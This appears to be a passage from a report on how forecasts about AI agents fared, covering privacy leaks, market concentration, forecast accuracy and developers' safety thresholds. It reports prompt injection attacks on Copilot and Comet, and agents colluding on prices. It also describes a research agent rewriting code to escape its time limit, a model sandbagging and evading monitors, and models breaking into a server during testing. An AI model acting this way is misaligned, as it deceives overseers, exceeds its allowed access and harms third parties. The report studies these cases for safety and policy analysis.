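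### Trust, privacy and access

The invented citations that lawyers have submitted to courts are enough to confirm that people trust assistants with work they cannot do reliably.

The prediction about privacy was unusually precise. In June 2025 the security company Aim disclosed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak confidential data without anyone clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported that no customers had been affected. Security researchers also found that Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, could follow instructions planted in web pages, and that links could extract data from services connected to it. These cases confirm that data can leak in the predicted way, but there is little public evidence that such leaks have caused serious harm.

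Access has been unequal, which was easy to predict. When OpenAI launched Operator, its first browser agent, in January 2025, only Americans who paid $200 a month could use it. Prices have since fallen, and Meta offers most of Muse free, so the important gap may soon be between people with good agents and people with mediocre ones.

### Who controls the agents people use

Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues studied depend on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. Apart from those three companies, only Chinese developers run their own models. A price rise, a breakdown or a new fault at one of the three can therefore affect many products at once. Twenty-three of the 30 agents are fully closed, so outsiders cannot inspect or modify even the software around the model. The index somewhat exaggerates this concentration because it includes only agents that were popular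 or came from a large or prominent company.

In 2024, Lazar thought that whether agents strengthened the platforms would depend on whether people could run agents themselves. A year later, he was more definite that agents would strengthen the platforms. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became very popular in early 2026, is one test of his earlier hope. People install it on their own computers, but most connect it to a commercial model that runs on a company's servers, so who owns the model has mattered more than where the agent runs. OpenClaw's creator joined OpenAI within weeks.

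Lazar also named Apple as a prime candidate to build an attention guardian independent of the major platforms. In January 2026, Apple announced that a new version of Siri would be based on Google's Gemini.

Platforms also have power because they decide whether to let agents in. Amazon threatened Perplexity with legal action because Comet shopped on Amazon's site without identifying itself as an agent, and sued in November 2025. Amazon has a real security concern, but it also sells advertising aimed at human shoppers and has its own shopping assistant. The large banks that restrict agents are in much the same position.

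The evidence supports concentration, though in a more complicated form than Lazar described. Of the three companies whose models dominate, only Google was a major consumer platform before language models. OpenAI and Anthropic are newcomers, and their rise could weaken Amazon or Meta even while it makes users more dependent on a few companies. It is too early to say whether agents have increased the old platforms' power overall.

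### Assistants that deal with one another

Only six of the 30 agents in the index support the Agent2Agent protocol, a standard that lets agents from different developers work together, and all six are business products. Most evidence about how agents interact therefore comes from simulations.

In 2025, Microsoft researchers built an artificial market called Magentic Marketplace, where 100 agents bought for customers and 300 sold for businesses. The buyers tended to accept the first offer, so replying quickly gave a seller 10 to 30 times the advantage of offering better quality. In a real market, this would reward businesses for speed rather than quality. The same year, Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues had agents haggle over consumer goods. Agents built on stronger models got better prices, and some weaker ones overspent their budgets. This connects two of Gabriel and colleagues' predictions, because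 unequal access does more harm when assistants negotiate against each other.

Their closing list of risks covers assistants that fail to cooperate, but not assistants whose cooperation serves their goals and harms third parties. For example, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer showed in 2024 that agents using GPT-4 to set prices for competing firms soon charged more than a competitive market would allow, though nobody had told them to collude. The British test of July 2026, in which agents helped one another, is another example.

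Field evidence is limited. Moltbook, a social network for agents that opened in January 2026, is less of a natural experiment than it first appeared. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people were behind its 1.5 million registered agents and that humans could post as agents, so nobody can tell how much of the conversation was spontaneous.

### Which kind of finding held up

The table sorts the main predictions by Brey's levels and uses the same verdicts as for the 2021 taxonomy.

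| Prediction | Level | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent language leads people to attribute feelings to software | Technology | Came about, but was already visible |
| Hidden instructions make an assistant leak data | Technology | Open; demonstrated in real products |
| Assistants manipulate users for the developer's benefit | Artifact | Came about in companion apps |
| Developers change or withdraw assistants that people depend on | Artifact | Came about |
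| Companies that run intermediaries gain great power over users | Artifact | Open; a few companies own most of the models |
| Attention guardians weaken the platforms | Artifact | Open; no widely used product |
| Some users become emotionally dependent | Application | Came about for a small share |
| An owner uses companions to change users' politics | Application | Open |
| Better-off people get better assistants | Application | Came about |
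| Competing assistants make everyone worse off | Application | Open; simulations only |

The artifact level produced the most useful successes. Findings about the technology were safe predictions, but they mostly described faults that researchers had already seen. The artifact-level findings about manipulation and withdrawal were real forecasts, at least in their scale, and a designer could tell from them what to change. They probably proved accurate because they depended on the developer's interests, which were easier to predict in 2024 than users' reactions. Ten predictions are too few to be conclusive, and other people might classify some of them differently.

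The two methods fail in different ways. Gabriel and colleagues covered far more topics and matched their risks with recommendations. But, as in the 2021 taxonomy, they wrote that nearly everything "may" happen, so none of their main predictions is a false alarm or could easily have been one. A designer with money for one safeguard would not learn from the report which to choose. Lazar described a few products and explained who would control each of them. His claims were specific enough to be wrong, and some were, but readers knew what to look for afterwards.

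### Google and its own advice

A company that sells assistants gains from making them look both important and manageable, so Google's researchers had a conflict of interest. They were open about it, warning that developers might put profit ahead of users' well-being and describing dependence and flattery as products of commercial incentives. Unlike most philosophers, they also had access to engineers who knew which capabilities were coming.

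The clearest sign of partiality is that the closing list of risks to society leaves out the concentration of market power in a few technology companies, which Lazar put near the centre of his assessment. The list does include misinformation, unemployment, unequal access and environmental damage. Four months later a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. In September 2025 he barred it from making exclusive deals to distribute several products, including the Gemini app, because he feared it might dominate assistants in the same way. One omission does not prove that the employer influenced the list, and academics have blind spots too, but a reader would have needed an outside assessment to find this risk.

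Google has followed the advice unevenly in its products. Gabriel and colleagues asked for evaluation beyond the model alone, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use is one of the four agents in the index with its own safety document. Gabriel and colleagues also suggested age restrictions as one way to protect vulnerable users. In May 2025, Google began offering Gemini to children under 13 whose accounts were managed by their parents, who could switch it off.

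They advised that assistants should not claim to have feelings or a personal history unless a user has asked for a persona with a justifiable aim. A lawsuit filed in March 2026 alleges that Gemini played the part of a Florida man's wife before he killed himself. Google responded that Gemini had told him it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis line many times. Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (2026) reports another suit, from November, which alleges that Gemini helped a 13-year-old girl plan her suicide. No court has ruled on either suit.

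Google also moved closer to Character.AI, whose whole business was personas. In August 2024 it licensed the company's technology and rehired its founders in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion. When the Florida mother sued both companies, Google argued, as Moen reports, that it had neither made nor distributed the app. That may be a good legal defence, but the researchers' advice evidently did not stop the deal.

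### What changed by 2025

*We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, 2025), which three of the report's authors wrote with the sociologist James Evans, keeps the report's standard for relationships. An agent should benefit its user, respect the user's autonomy, show appropriate care and help the user flourish, which includes adding to human friendships rather than replacing them. The paper also keeps the concern about products shutting down, and adds that developers should be open about how long a product will last and let users take their data elsewhere.

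Their fears about what an agent might do changed the most. In 2024 they wrote a good deal about misunderstood instructions. By 2025 they had the example of a research agent that tried to rewrite the code to remove a time limit. About a year before the British test, they warned that agents might take forbidden shortcuts and even deceive the people running an experiment.

They proposed, as a starting point, that an agent should not do anything that would be illegal for its user. This rule is much easier to apply than balancing the interests of users, developers and society, but it doesn't help in cases the law does not address. They also suggested agents that monitor other agents, systems for reporting incidents across the industry, and randomised trials of long-term use.

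The article is only a few pages long and leaves out almost all of the earlier discussion of unequal access and the environment. It still does not cover market concentration. All four authors had positions at Google.

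## How forecasts of AI capabilities have fared

An ethicist who follows Brey's method relies on engineers, existing forecasts, surveys and expert panels to predict the future. If these sources are wrong about what agents will be able to do, the ethical assessment starts from the same mistake. Researchers have been checking old technology forecasts for about fifty years, and some AI forecasts are now old enough to check too.

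### From the telephone to the battlefield

Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at MIT, studied how people between 1876 and the Second World War expected the telephone to change society. Elon University lists many of the expectations he recorded in his 1983 book *Forecasting the Telephone*. People thought the telephone would help democracy, reduce loneliness, let workers leave the cities, harm the art of writing and promote world peace. Some thought it would help the police, and others thought it would help criminals. Pool noticed that the people who expected it to defeat crime were journalists and reformers, rather than telephone engineers or experts on policing. He also found the outcomes hard to establish. "Post-diction is almost as hard as prediction," he wrote, in a passage quoted in American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight*.

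Forecasters have generally predicted technologies more accurately than their effects. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions from those years with the outcomes. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to coming true, and predictions about a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. For example, according to *Rare Opportunity or History Revisited?* (Anderson, 2023), many people first saw the telegraph as a defence against monopoly, but within a few decades one company, Western Union, controlled it across the United States.

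In 1968 a group of American experts published a book of forecasts for 2018. The Frailest Thing's *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?* describes a review by the historian Jill Lepore, who found that most of the machines they expected now exist, but that their consequences have been very different from those forecast. One contributor, Pool, foresaw a researcher at a desk combining people's shopping, school and social security records. He asked whether the law would allow this but declined to answer. An ethicist could have started work on that question in 1968.

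Later researchers calculated success rates. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright 2002), eight experts rated 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as very likely by 2000. Kahn and Wiener were right about business computers but wrong about human hibernation. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues 2013) compared forecasting methods and time spans. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) checked 435 forecasts about technology, population, energy and the economy, all for at least ten years ahead. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti 2018), ten US Army scientists judged 81 forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020.

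| Study | What counted as a success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Albright | Experts judged that the innovation had arrived | About 45%, but about 80% for computers and communication |
| Fye and colleagues | The event occurred near the predicted date | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond that |
| Mullins | The event occurred near the predicted date | 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20, 36% beyond 20 |
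| Kott and Perconti | A working system existed somewhere in the world | 76%, counting partial successes |

The rates differ so much partly because the tests differ. In Mullins's test, "near" means within 30 percent of the forecast's time span, so an event forecast for 20 years ahead has to occur within six years of the predicted date. A weapon that arrived ten years early would fail this test but pass Kott and Perconti's. They also removed the forecasters' qualifications, such as "if research goes well", and did not count important technologies that nobody had predicted. Mullins's steady rates are a little misleading because the allowed margin grows from three years for a ten-year forecast to nine for a thirty-year one.

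Mullins found that 48 percent of forecasts based on numerical trends succeeded, compared with 16 percent of those based on expert opinion. But 60 of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single 1964 study, and half of the 80 trend forecasts came from a United Nations report on urban and rural populations, which change slowly. The difference may therefore be partly due to the subjects rather than the methods, which makes it weak evidence against Brey's expert panels.

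Overconfidence has been a more consistent problem. In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) notes that Kahn and Wiener apparently expected 90 to 95 percent of the forecasts on their list to come true, about twice the share that did.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. They gave probabilities, argued with one another, and could revise their forecasts until 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

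Four of these concerned tests of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities the two groups assigned to the results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
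| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four results were unrelated, the experts' forecasts would put the chance of all four occurring at about 1 in 500, and the superforecasters' at about 1 in 32,000. These odds exaggerate the failure, because the same advances in language models improved all four results, which makes the forecasters' error closer to one large mistake than four separate ones.

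ETICA's assessors had also underestimated AI, along with cloud computing. But forecasters do not underestimate every technology. The tournament's participants were too optimistic about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. The experts' median forecast for 2024 was 0.6 million tonnes a year and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

Neither group was reliably better overall. Individual participants also failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical participant's, but it did not clearly beat the formula. The Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly. A panel can still be useful for judging whether a trend will continue, but an ethicist who commissions one should compare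 its answers with the trend.

### Faster and slower than expected

FrontierMath is a mathematics benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI. Its hardest part, Tier 4, contains problems that can take specialists weeks to solve. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best AI score was about 5 percent. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish the best models. The revision makes the two scores slightly less comparable, but it can't explain a change of that size.

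This took 14 months. The ETICA project lasted 25 months, so a team that began a study of the same length when Tier 4 appeared would still be working on it in the summer of 2027. The team's description of AI's mathematical ability from the start of the study would be out of date by the time it wrote its report.

Some forecasts based on trends have done better. MIT CBMM's *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days of the Anthropocene*, a 2025 talk, discusses the length of tasks that AI can complete, which was doubling about every seven months. The speaker extended this trend to predict that models would have an even chance of completing a full day's intellectual work in early 2027. Agents now often finish software tasks of that length, so for software the predicted date was about right or slightly too late. The forecast is harder to judge for work with no quick test of success,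 such as negotiating a lease.

Other forecasts overestimated the pace of progress. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario of the next few years. *AI 2027* predicted that by mid-2025 agents would score 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. The best scores that summer were about 75 percent, and none reached 85 by the end of the year. The group later graded its own predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65 percent of the expected pace. At that rate, a change expected after 12 months takes about 18.

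Experts have also overestimated how useful AI coding tools would be. In early 2025 METR, which evaluates AI models, gave 16 experienced programmers a total of 246 tasks and randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Economists had predicted that AI would cut the time by 39 percent, and machine learning researchers had predicted 38 percent. The programmers instead took 19 percent longer with AI. Those tools are now out of date. METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer ones, but many programmers were so reluctant to work without AI that METR could not measure the effect reliably.

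Adoption was also slower than some developers had suggested. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in January 2025 that agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. In a McKinsey survey that summer, 23 percent of respondents said their organisations were expanding the use of agents in at least one part of the business. In any single function, such as marketing or finance, no more than 10 percent said so. An ethicist who had relied on Altman would have greatly overestimated how many people would be dealing with agents by the end of 2025.

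### Whether engineers are enough

Brey thinks that engineers can usually tell the ethicist enough about the technology level. The tournament gives this some support. Experts had given the four AI results an average probability of 24.6 percent, compared with 9.7 percent from the superforecasters, though even the experts thought the results unlikely. Fye and colleagues also found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while numerical methods were best at predicting when. But Wise found that general technical expertise made little difference to accuracy and that expertise in the particular field made none.

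Brey mainly wants engineers to explain how techniques work, which is easier than forecasting. In 2022 an engineer could have explained that a language model learns from text and produces text, and an ethicist could have inferred that an agent built on one would have to read its owner's letters. But the engineer could not have reliably predicted how soon such a model would solve olympiad problems. That question belongs partly to the technology level, because the technology and artifact levels blend in a general-purpose model. So even at the technology level, the ethicist needs test results over time as well as engineers' explanations, and should ask the engineers what could break the trend.

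Engineers are less reliable at predicting what people will do with a technology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because software would outperform them within five years, or possibly ten. Software now reads some kinds of scan very well, but hospitals still need radiologists, and a country that had followed Hinton's advice would now have too few. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had 55 percent more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016. Hinton later explained that he had been thinking only about analysing images. Radiologists also advise other doctors, carry out procedures and talk to patients, which an ethicist could have learned by asking them.

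### The wrong date

A forecast can be wrong about when a capability will arrive and still support a sound ethical analysis. Suppose that in 2022 a university chose its mathematics students with a problem-solving exam that they took at home. The superforecasters' median date for olympiad gold was 2035, and an ethicist who accepted it might have reasoned as follows:

1. Around 2035, a program will be able to solve problems of this kind.
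2. Applicants will then be able to submit its answers as their own, and the examiners will not be able to tell.
3. Honest applicants will lose places to cheats.
4. The university should therefore supervise the exam.

AI reached the gold standard in 2025, ten years earlier than forecast. This makes only the date in the first step of the assessment wrong, because the harm, the people who suffer it and the remedy are unchanged.

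The mistake would still have done harm. If the university had planned to open supervised exam centres in 2034, it would have run unfair admissions for nine years. The ethicist might also have ranked the problem too low because it seemed distant. In practice, the ethicist can work out how long the remedy takes to put in place. If booking rooms and supervisors takes a year, the university can wait for signs that the capability is close, such as programs that solve the easier problems. Waiting is much riskier if the remedy is a new law that takes five years.

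A date that is wrong by many decades can do more damage, because the university, or exams in general, may have changed beyond recognition.

### The wrong kind of system

A more serious error is to predict the wrong kind of system. *Asking the wrong questions* (Evans, 2017) gives the example of forecasters who imagined a machine that would print a facsimile of the newspaper at home. People got general-purpose computers instead. An ethicist who studied the newspaper machine might have worried about paper waste and delivery boys' jobs, but nothing about it would have suggested that strangers could use a reader's computer to steal their savings.

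AI agents provide a more recent case. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei and five colleagues described a robot that earns a reward for moving a box across a room. The robot knocks over a vase in its path because the reward takes no account of the vase. They meant this as an illustration, not a forecast. But suppose an ethicist had assumed that future agents would be like this robot, learning by trial and error to maximise a reward and knowing almost nothing else. The obvious remedy would have been to include more of what people care about in the reward, or to penalise the robot for disturbing its surroundings.

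Today's agents are first trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so they can usually tell that a vase matters to its owner. But this does not guarantee good behaviour, as researchers found with Mythos 5 when they recreated the British test. Telling such an agent what people value would not solve the problem, because it already has that information. The ethicist would also have missed problems that come from learning from text and acting on it, such as instructions hidden in a letter and the copying of authors' books.

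Part of the analysis would still have held, however. Amodei and colleagues also warned about reward hacking, which is now common. That warning still applies because developers still train systems to achieve a measurable score. The vase example assumed an ignorant robot, an assumption that is now largely out of date. An ethicist who learns that the expected system has turned out differently can therefore check whether each old finding relied on the feature that changed.

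This check is much easier if the original assessment gave its reasons. A bare list of risks, such as "side effects" and "reward hacking", would not show which items to keep.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Informed people have drawn very different conclusions from the same recent progress. On 13 November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews many leading AI researchers, said he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Two weeks later the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median estimate for full automation. He gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

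Erdil and Patel have both moved their forecasts earlier. In 2025 Erdil and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu told Patel that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, would take another three decades. Patel was then more optimistic than Erdil but still cautious, saying on the Limitless Podcast that AGI had a 60 percent chance of arriving by 2040. These estimates concern slightly different events, so the size of each change is uncertain.

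In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) explained his caution by observing that AI companies were paying for elaborate practice environments to teach models skills such as using a web browser or building a spreadsheet. He thought this would be pointless if the companies were close to a system that could learn on the job as people do. The speed of AI's progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his mind.

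How much mathematics should count as evidence depends on an older disagreement. In *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*, a discussion between Erdil and Matthew Barnett, Erdil expected AI to transform the economy in 30 to 35 years or more, and Barnett in 10 to 15. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* attributes the difference to a disagreement about whether acting as an agent is a much harder problem than specialised intelligence. If it is, a model could prove famous theorems and still be unable to run a small firm for a year. Mathematics is also unusually well suited to training AI, because a computer can check a proof, while nobody can check so quickly whether a firm's agent was right to drop a supplier. But much of AI research consists of writing code and running experiments with measurable results, so it resembles mathematics more than most office work does. Patel's forecast about AI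 researchers is therefore easier to defend than his forecast about every field.

In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no relation to their beliefs about the long-term risks, so an ethicist cannot settle the matter by following whoever did best in the past. Tying safeguards to what agents can do avoids the need to choose a date, but somebody still has to decide how soon to start preparing the safeguards. On that question, Patel and Erdil are closer than their dates suggest, because even Erdil's 20 percent is more than twice the probability that the tournament's experts gave to an AI winning olympiad gold.

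## Thresholds and scenarios for agents not yet built

Companies and regulators have to prepare for new agents whether Patel or Erdil is right about the date. AI developers rely mainly on thresholds, which require safeguard Y to be in place if a model can do X. Regulators and researchers also write scenarios, which describe several possible futures and the problems each would bring. In principle, neither method requires predicting when a capability will arrive.

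### Thresholds for AI that does research

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that lists dangerous capabilities and how the company plans to respond to them. All three frameworks include the ability to do AI research, because it could make every other danger arrive sooner.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, sets this threshold at the point where either Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research. Doubling is a demanding standard, because if models normally improve ninefold in a year, by a measure that combines computing power and efficiency, they would have to make two years' progress in one and improve 81-fold.

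A separate threshold for autonomy applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly commit sabotage with catastrophic results. The developer of such a system should make a strong argument that it will not do so. Anthropic expects the threshold to matter first inside AI companies, where an agent might influence how its successors are trained and tested.

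OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, sets two levels of capability. OpenAI will not release a model that reaches High until the risks have been sufficiently reduced, and a model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development. For self-improvement, High means that the model helps each researcher as much as a good mid-career engineer would. Critical means that the model is a superhuman research scientist, or that progress runs at five times the 2024 rate for several months. Long-range autonomy has no threshold and is one of several "research" categories. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that these also include hiding capabilities, evading safeguards and preventing shutdown.

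The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework has one level for models that substantially accelerate AI development, for example by doubling its speed, and another for models that could automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams. It treats autonomy as a question of control. A model reaches the relevant level when it understands its situation, and can evade basic oversight, well enough that Google cannot rule out the model undermining human control.

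Thresholds based on the speed of progress give a late warning. A company that waits for several months of very fast progress will learn that it has crossed the threshold only after AI has been doing the research for months. Anthropic partly avoids this delay by counting a doubling that it expects as well as one that it observes, but that means relying on a forecast.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explicitly asks for forecasts. The code is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way to show compliance with the AI Act, and all three companies have signed it. They must always assess four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. They must also look for other large-scale risks, including risks to fundamental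 rights, and write scenarios of how each risk might come about. They then define tiers of risk, describe the safeguards each tier would need, and estimate when they will have a model that passes the next tier. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities.

### Testing the "if"

Nordmann objected to moving from "if" to "then" without showing that the "if" was likely. With a threshold, the company writes down the "if" in advance, tests each new model for it, and takes on the duty only when the model meets the condition or the tests cannot rule it out. Because testers can report what an existing model did and where it failed, "we cannot rule it out" is a reasonable argument about that model, though a poor one about machines fifty years away.

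This answers most of Nordmann's objection, but someone still has to choose which capabilities should have a threshold, and that choice relies on foresight. The method also depends on the tests, which have become less reliable as models have improved.

In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, which was the company's threshold at the time (Anthropic, 2026). It admitted that ruling this ability out was becoming difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". OpenAI also had difficulty assessing GPT-6 Astra, which scored 100 percent on a public test of exploiting known security flaws. OpenAI had to build a new test because Astra might have seen the answers in training.

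A model might also fail a test on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when researchers instructed Astra to underperform, it could do so without its monitors noticing. There is no sign that Astra did this unprompted. But if a model can hide its abilities, a low score is weaker evidence that a threshold is still far off.

### What happened at the thresholds

The table lists the main occasions on which a company reached a threshold, came close to one, or could not rule it out.

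| Date | Model | Finding | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic could not rule out significant help with chemical or biological weapons | Release with stronger security and filters |
| June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Early warning for cyberattacks, below the threshold itself | More frequent tests and faster work on safeguards |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI treated it as High for biology | Release with added safeguards |
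| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | AI research threshold not reached, but hard to rule out | A published report on the risk of sabotage |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI treated it as High for cybersecurity | Release with monitoring and restricted access |
| August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical for cybersecurity | Partial pauses, then release in September |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | High for AI self-improvement | Release |

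So companies have generally added safeguards when they recognised a threshold, which is more than the ETICA project can show.

Astra is the most demanding case so far. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for the model. A model reaches that level if it can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not meet new security rules, isolated its test environments and monitored the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and released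 the model two days later, limiting its most advanced security skills to selected users.

The safeguards were substantial, and some worked in tests. Astra refused 91.5 percent of disguised requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI decided for itself that the remaining risk was acceptable, less than four weeks after the first announcement. It was also relying partly on monitors, a safeguard that Astra had weakened. OpenAI found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and could sometimes evade the monitors when told to.

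The threshold may also have been too high. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test in July, the company had not rated any model Critical. Its framework therefore required safeguards before release but not during development, when the break-in happened. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if such an attack did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Another expert thought the threshold might require a more serious flaw, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system. Wording such as "many hardened real-world critical systems" allows both readings.

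Outsiders have even less evidence when the subject is AI research. According to *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, self-improvement was the only tracked category that no outside body had tested for GPT-5.5. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in this category and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol below it. The rating probably changed little in practice, because the framework's main requirement at High is tight security, which Astra's Critical rating for cybersecurity already required.

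### When a company moves the line

Companies set their own thresholds and can change them. In the first version of its policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if safeguards were not ready in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. A year later Anthropic reported that it had failed to follow the policy in several small ways. One round of tests was three days late, for example, and the company responded by lengthening the interval between tests from three months to six.

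Some later changes clarified the policy. In March 2025, Anthropic separated automating a junior researcher's work from dramatically accelerating AI progress. In April 2026, it specified that "doubling" referred to the pace of progress, since researchers could become twice as productive without progress going twice as fast.

Two other changes are harder to defend. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic stopped requiring its stronger security standard to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. It first applied that standard eight days later, to Claude Opus 4. On 24 February 2026, it replaced the whole policy, two weeks after admitting how hard the junior researcher threshold had become to rule out. The new policy has no threshold at that level, though its sabotage rule requires a similar safety argument and could apply earlier.

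The new policy also withdrew Anthropic's promise to act alone. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and commits to following those recommendations only when it can be confident that competitors are following them too. It argues that if a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) had already made a similar exception, which allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

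The argument is reasonable, and a company that accepts it would be wrong to promise otherwise. But it makes the "then" weakest under intense competition, when companies are also most tempted to hurry. Anthropic itself concludes that third parties should decide whether developers' safety arguments are good enough.

### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety-related work.

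No threshold required the delay, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects stopping AI development, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but argues for slowing down enough to proceed safely. The company's leaders delayed because they judged that the situation called for it. Such judgement can respond to dangers that nobody listed in advance, but outsiders cannot predict it or hold anyone to it. Earlier in the year, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had made this point about slowdowns to Fortune (2026), asking for "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

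*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project instead calculated how much the pause would delay dangerous capabilities. Its median estimate was two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

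Both can be right, because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the company gives up some of its lead without holding back the field much. The estimate also comes from a highly uncertain model of future AI progress, and the same group's scenario for 2025 predicted faster progress than occurred. The delay's main value will depend on whether Anthropic's security and alignment are better in January, which a calculation about dates does not measure.

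As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that keeping this up while AI was taking over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks, and of nearly all office work by about four. He would rather limit the computing power that companies may spend on AI research than block models that cross a threshold. He thinks decisions to block a model will unavoidably involve contested judgement calls for now. Inspectors could check computing power more easily, although limiting it would also slow harmless research.

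### Harms without a threshold

None of these frameworks would have flagged the retired teacher's problem, because her agent can harm her without having any dangerous ability. They would also miss the harm to the landlord's rejected applicants, because each refusal is small.

The companies chose this limit deliberately. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Discrimination is measurable but not new, and emotional dependence develops slowly. Anthropic focuses its policy on catastrophic risks and deals with other concerns through its rules for users and its research on AI's effects on society. There is a good case for keeping these frameworks narrow, because a short list is easier to enforce than ETICA's 400 concerns, but readers may take "below the threshold" to mean "safe".

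Which capabilities are tracked as dangers depends heavily on who draws up the list, as the example of persuasion shows. OpenAI included it in its first framework, from 2023, and dropped it in the 2025 revision. The EU code then required companies to assess harmful manipulation. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit the EU code and Californian law. It includes tiers for manipulation and for loss of control.

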